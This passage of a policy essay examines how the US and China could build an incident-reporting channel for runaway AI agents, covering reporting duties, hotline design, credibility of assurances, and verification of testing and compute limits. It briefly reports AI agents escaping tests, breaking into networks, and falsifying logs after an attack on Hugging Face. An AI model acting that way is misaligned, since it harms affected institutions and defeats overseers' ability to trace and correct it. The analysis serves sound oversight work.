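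In the Chengdu case, the first message would probably be a question from Beijing, because the hospital would know about the outage before the company knew its agent was involved. To answer it, Washington would need an office that could ask every large American developer, within hours, whether one of its agents had been active on the hospital's network. Beijing would need the same for Chinese developers. Companies would be reluctant to help, since their records show what they are training and how. They might also suspect that a rival government had invented an incident to find out what they were working on.

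### From the company to the government

If the company finds that its agent was responsible, it has reasons to delay reporting this, including the risk of lawsuits or lost customers and the wish to keep an unreleased model secret. Kwon gave a more innocent reason for OpenAI's delay, saying that the company wanted to understand more of the facts. He said it had since learned that it is "better to inform even with partial information".

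A legal duty to report would take this decision away from the company. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) describes US oversight as light. The government merely encourages companies to give it access to their models, and some recent break-ins became known only because the companies reported them. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents, but to a state office, not to the federal officials who would have to warn Beijing. RAND found that China has more reporting rules, but its 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public, so they might not cover an agent that escaped from an internal test. Australia is considering mandatory reports of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and OpenAI says it would welcome them.

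The report also has to reach somebody who can act on it. OpenAI sent its warning to Services Australia's email address for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, and they took until 15 September to confirm the flaw. If a hospital network had been down, Chinese officials would have reached their own conclusions long before then.

Copying the American and Russian Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which exchange arms control notices around the clock, would solve the problem of messages going unread. But Al-Sayed, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, points out that a government sending a notice about its own missiles already has the facts, whereas with AI the company has them. Al-Sayed concludes that copying the centers is pointless without regulation of AI companies. That seems slightly too strong, because even without such regulation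 Beijing would gain a place to send its question, though it might wait a long time for the answer.

### What the government has to decide

American officials would first have to judge whether the company's account was accurate. Triolo suggests technical staff could work through existing AI safety institutes or new regulators. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has staff who test models, but it would need the company's cooperation to examine this one.

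The channel's American staff would also have to find out whether an American intelligence agency was involved. Such agencies hide operations from most of their own government, so the staff could tell Beijing in good faith that no American agency had attacked the hospital and be wrong. One false assurance would make every later one less credible. The staff would need a way to check with the agencies, and permission to say nothing. But if Washington had promptly denied responsibility for nine disruptions and then refused to comment on the tenth, Beijing would conclude that the United States was responsible for it. China would have the same difficulty with its own agencies.

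The governments would also need a threshold for reporting incidents. Chan expects them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, while Triolo thinks the likely trigger is an agent getting into a website or other online resource without permission. The Chengdu outage would meet both tests, but the Medicare breach would meet only Triolo's because it caused no such harm. Melanie Sisson of Brookings would include deliberate attacks using AI as well as research accidents. Both governments might gladly report an attack by criminals, but neither would report an attack it had carried out itself.

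A reporting threshold based on harm produces few messages, but they come too late to prevent the harm. One based on access gives earlier warning but produces many more messages. The governments could use both, with an immediate call for anything that affects hospitals, power, banking or military networks and a weekly summary of the rest. They would have to agree on which networks count as urgent without telling a rival exactly which ones matter most.

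The United States and China could build on existing work to agree on vocabulary. Experts from Brookings and Tsinghua University have published parallel American and Chinese definitions of AI terms in national security, last updated in January 2026. But according to China Focus, there is no mechanism for bringing these definitions into the work of the US standards agency.

### The message, and whether to believe it

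The first message can be short. It should give the time of the incident, the systems affected, whether the agent is still running, what the company has done to stop it, and whom to call. It need not reveal how capable the model is or how the company trained it. Al-Sayed sees a benefit in the fixed, brief format of the nuclear notices, because agreeing on a format makes governments think about technical and organisational questions beforehand.

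Hospital engineers will want more information, above all about the flaw that let the agent in. China's 2021 rules on software vulnerabilities forbid people from giving details of an undisclosed flaw to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. If a Chinese company's AI agent disabled an American hospital, the company could tell the software's maker about the flaw, but it might not be allowed to tell the hospital.

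Beijing then has to decide whether to believe that the outage was an accident. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, says neither government has a clear way to convince the other that such an incident is not an attack. The stakes would be higher if the agent had entered a military network. Al-Sayed notes that the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review suggests the United States might use nuclear weapons to respond to some non-nuclear attacks with strategic effects, which may include cyberattacks. Faulty AI has reportedly led to one close call already. During the American military operation against Iran in spring 2026, a false intelligence report generated by AI nearly "started a war" between the United States and China, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026).

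How much a message should reassure Beijing depends on how likely an attacker would be to send the same one. Let *p* be the probability of an accident before the message arrives, *a* the chance that a government would send it after an accident, and *b* the chance that it would send it after an attack. The probability of an accident after the message is:

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

Suppose Chinese officials think an accident and an attack are equally likely. If Washington would send an apology 90% of the time after an accident and 60% of the time after an attack, receiving one should raise their estimate of the probability that it was an accident only from 50% to 60%. If the message also contained instructions that stop the agent at once, and Washington would send such a message 90% of the time after an accident but only 10% of the time after an attack, the estimate should rise to 90%. The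 numbers are invented, but they show why a hotline that carries only assurances would achieve little.

A government's claim that an incident was an accident is more convincing if it comes with actions that would spoil a deliberate attack. The government could help end the outage, warn the victim before anyone there had noticed a problem, or let the other side's experts question the company's engineers. Computer logs are weaker evidence, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified theirs. The company will object to the questioning because explaining the accident would also reveal how its model works. An outside technical body that both governments trusted could question the engineers privately and report only whether the evidence fitted an accident, but no such body exists for the two countries.

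The channel must also be secure. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Securing the Signal* warns that crisis channels are increasingly vulnerable to political manipulation and technical exploitation. A forged message could cause the misunderstanding the channel is supposed to prevent, so both ends need equipment that confirms who sent each message.

Washington and Moscow set a precedent in 2013, when they extended the work of their nuclear centres to crises involving information technology. Barack Obama used the hotline on 31 October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election, so such a channel can carry accusations as well as assurances. American experience with Beijing is less encouraging. The two countries set up a defence telephone link in 2008, added video to it in 2015 and opened a hotline on cybercrime in 2016. According to another article in War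 on the Rocks, when tensions rose these channels generally failed to work as the United States had expected.

### After the network is running again

The hospital would want an explanation, repairs and probably money. Australia responded to the Medicare breach with a taskforce and a rapid review, and its government has considered whether OpenAI broke the law. Chinese investigators could do much less about a company in California, so they would need help from American officials.

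Al-Sayed worries that a channel between governments would draw attention away from the company's responsibility. Triolo thinks the channel will last only if it protects sensitive information. Both concerns are reasonable, and secrecy that keeps the governments talking could also spare the company embarrassment. One solution would be to keep the diplomatic messages confidential while the company's own regulator investigates and publishes its findings once the flaw is repaired. That again requires a regulator with the power to investigate.

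### Who comes to the table

The technical staff who answer these messages should ideally have met before. At the 2024 talks in Geneva, the American team consisted of technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, but Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. MacCarthy and Schonander say this mismatch is why the conversation drifted to politics and trade. If they are right, the governments can fix part of the problem by agreeing on the participants beforehand.

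The September 2026 session had the opposite problem. Bessent and He Lifeng were well matched, but both are economic officials. In July, MacCarthy and Schonander mentioned a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, one of its most senior leaders. They would welcome officials with enough authority to make decisions, provided technical experts from the main government agencies came too.

Safety institutes should be well suited to this work, but they also help their countries compete. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic cites CAISI's test of a DeepSeek model in arguing that the US should extend its lead. Such tests are useful for safety, but a Chinese company that told CAISI about an accident could reasonably fear that the details would appear in CAISI's next comparison of American and Chinese models.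 CAISI could separate the staff who handle incidents from those who run the comparisons, but both jobs need the same scarce experts.

China's counterpart is harder to identify. The closest is the China AI Development and Safety Research Network. Researchers from three institutions, including Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of AI, set it up in February 2025. China Focus cites a Carnegie study that calls the network a "loose coalition", and adds that two members have direct government ties, which makes some Western researchers doubt its independence. Those ties could help an incident channel, since its messages have to reach the government anyway. The network's loose structure is the bigger drawback, because a channel needs one office that can answer at any hour.

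China is also not a member of the international network of government AI safety institutes, which launched in November 2024 to compare testing methods. In December 2025 the network replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science". Its members test Chinese models that are used worldwide, but Chinese government testers do not take part.

American export law adds another barrier. In 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu and the Beijing Academy of AI on its Entity List, so exporters need a licence to send them American technology. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, made the model that helped Hugging Face contain OpenAI's agents, and the academy helped found China's safety network. The listing doesn't forbid conversation, and published research is exempt, but an American laboratory might need a licence to send either of them an unpublished safety test. Washington could exempt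 incident reports and agreed safety tests while leaving both organisations on the list.

In early 2025, Chinese authorities reportedly advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Xiao suggests meeting online or in third countries. Online meetings remove the need to travel, but a researcher who fears breaking secrecy rules will be just as careful online as in person.

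### How much checking each measure needs

The incident channel has no means of verification or enforcement. War on the Rocks therefore classes it as a confidence-building measure (a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other) rather than arms control. The article adds that arms control for AI is difficult because cheating is hard to detect and governments don't want to disclose their capabilities. Some joint measures largely avoid these difficulties.

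| Measure | What the other country has to check | Can it do so now? |
|---|---|---|
| Incident alerts | Whether a particular message is true | Partly, by comparing it with what happened on its own networks |
| Exchanged test methods | Whether the method works | Yes, by trying it on its own models |
| Promises to test before release | Whether the company tested thoroughly, and released the model it had tested | Partly, and more easily for open models |
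| Limits on training | How much computation every large group of chips performs, and for what | Not reliably |

Exchanging test methods needs little checking because a useless method wastes only some of the recipient's time. If one government kept its best methods to itself, the other would be no worse off than before.

China's habit of publishing its models makes it easier to check a promise to test before release. CAISI can download a Chinese open-weight model and run its own tests. Chinese testers can't download a closed American model, and can send it questions only if the company lets them. Repeating the tests shows whether a model is dangerous, but not whether anyone tested it before release. To show that, a company could publish its test results before release with a hash of the weights. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file is altered. Once the weights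 were out, anyone could recompute the hash and confirm that the company had released the model it said it had tested. For a closed model, an inspector inside the company would have to make this check.

A hash can't show how hard the testers tried. Testers who want a reassuring result can stop after a few attempts, but AISI found with DeepSeek's V4-Pro that a model that refuses a dangerous task once may comply a few tries later. Evaluators working permanently inside the companies, as Amodei proposes, could watch the tests, but a Chinese evaluator inside an American laboratory is hard to imagine at present.

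Limits on training require the most verification. Bucknall and colleagues consider the methods immature, but Scher and colleagues are more hopeful, because training a very capable model takes so many chips that inspectors can look for the chips. Their proposed agreement would monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s and ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in training, and developers typically achieve about 40% of that. A single cluster of 16 H100s, the most that would escape monitoring, would therefore perform about 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and take almost five years to reach the banned level.

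The lower limit is much harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues want to require approval for runs above 10²² FLOP, but the same small, unmonitored cluster could reach that level in 18 days. The problem would grow each year as training methods improve. After four years of improvement at the rate they cite, the cluster would need only 22 days to match a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today.

The Shenzhen understanding on military AI might be even harder to verify, although it sounds modest. A drone that waits for a person's approval can look exactly like one that doesn't, and the difference may be a software setting that no armed force would show to a rival. Each country would have to rely on intelligence and on what it saw in exercises or war.

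Governments can also abandon voluntary measures easily. In 2023 Russia said it would stop sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. War on the Rocks points out that a departure from expected behaviour can still serve as an early warning. Such a warning is of some use in an alert system, but it does little to help a country that has already slowed its own AI training because it relied on another country's promise.

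A limit on training would also need an accurate count of chips. The United States would have to reveal the computing power of its military and intelligence agencies, and Chinese companies that had bought smuggled American chips would have to declare them to inspectors, thereby admitting that they had broken US export controls. Without a promise that declaring the chips would not lead to prosecutions or new sanctions, the companies would have a strong reason to hide them. The United States could hardly make that promise in talks that left out export controls.
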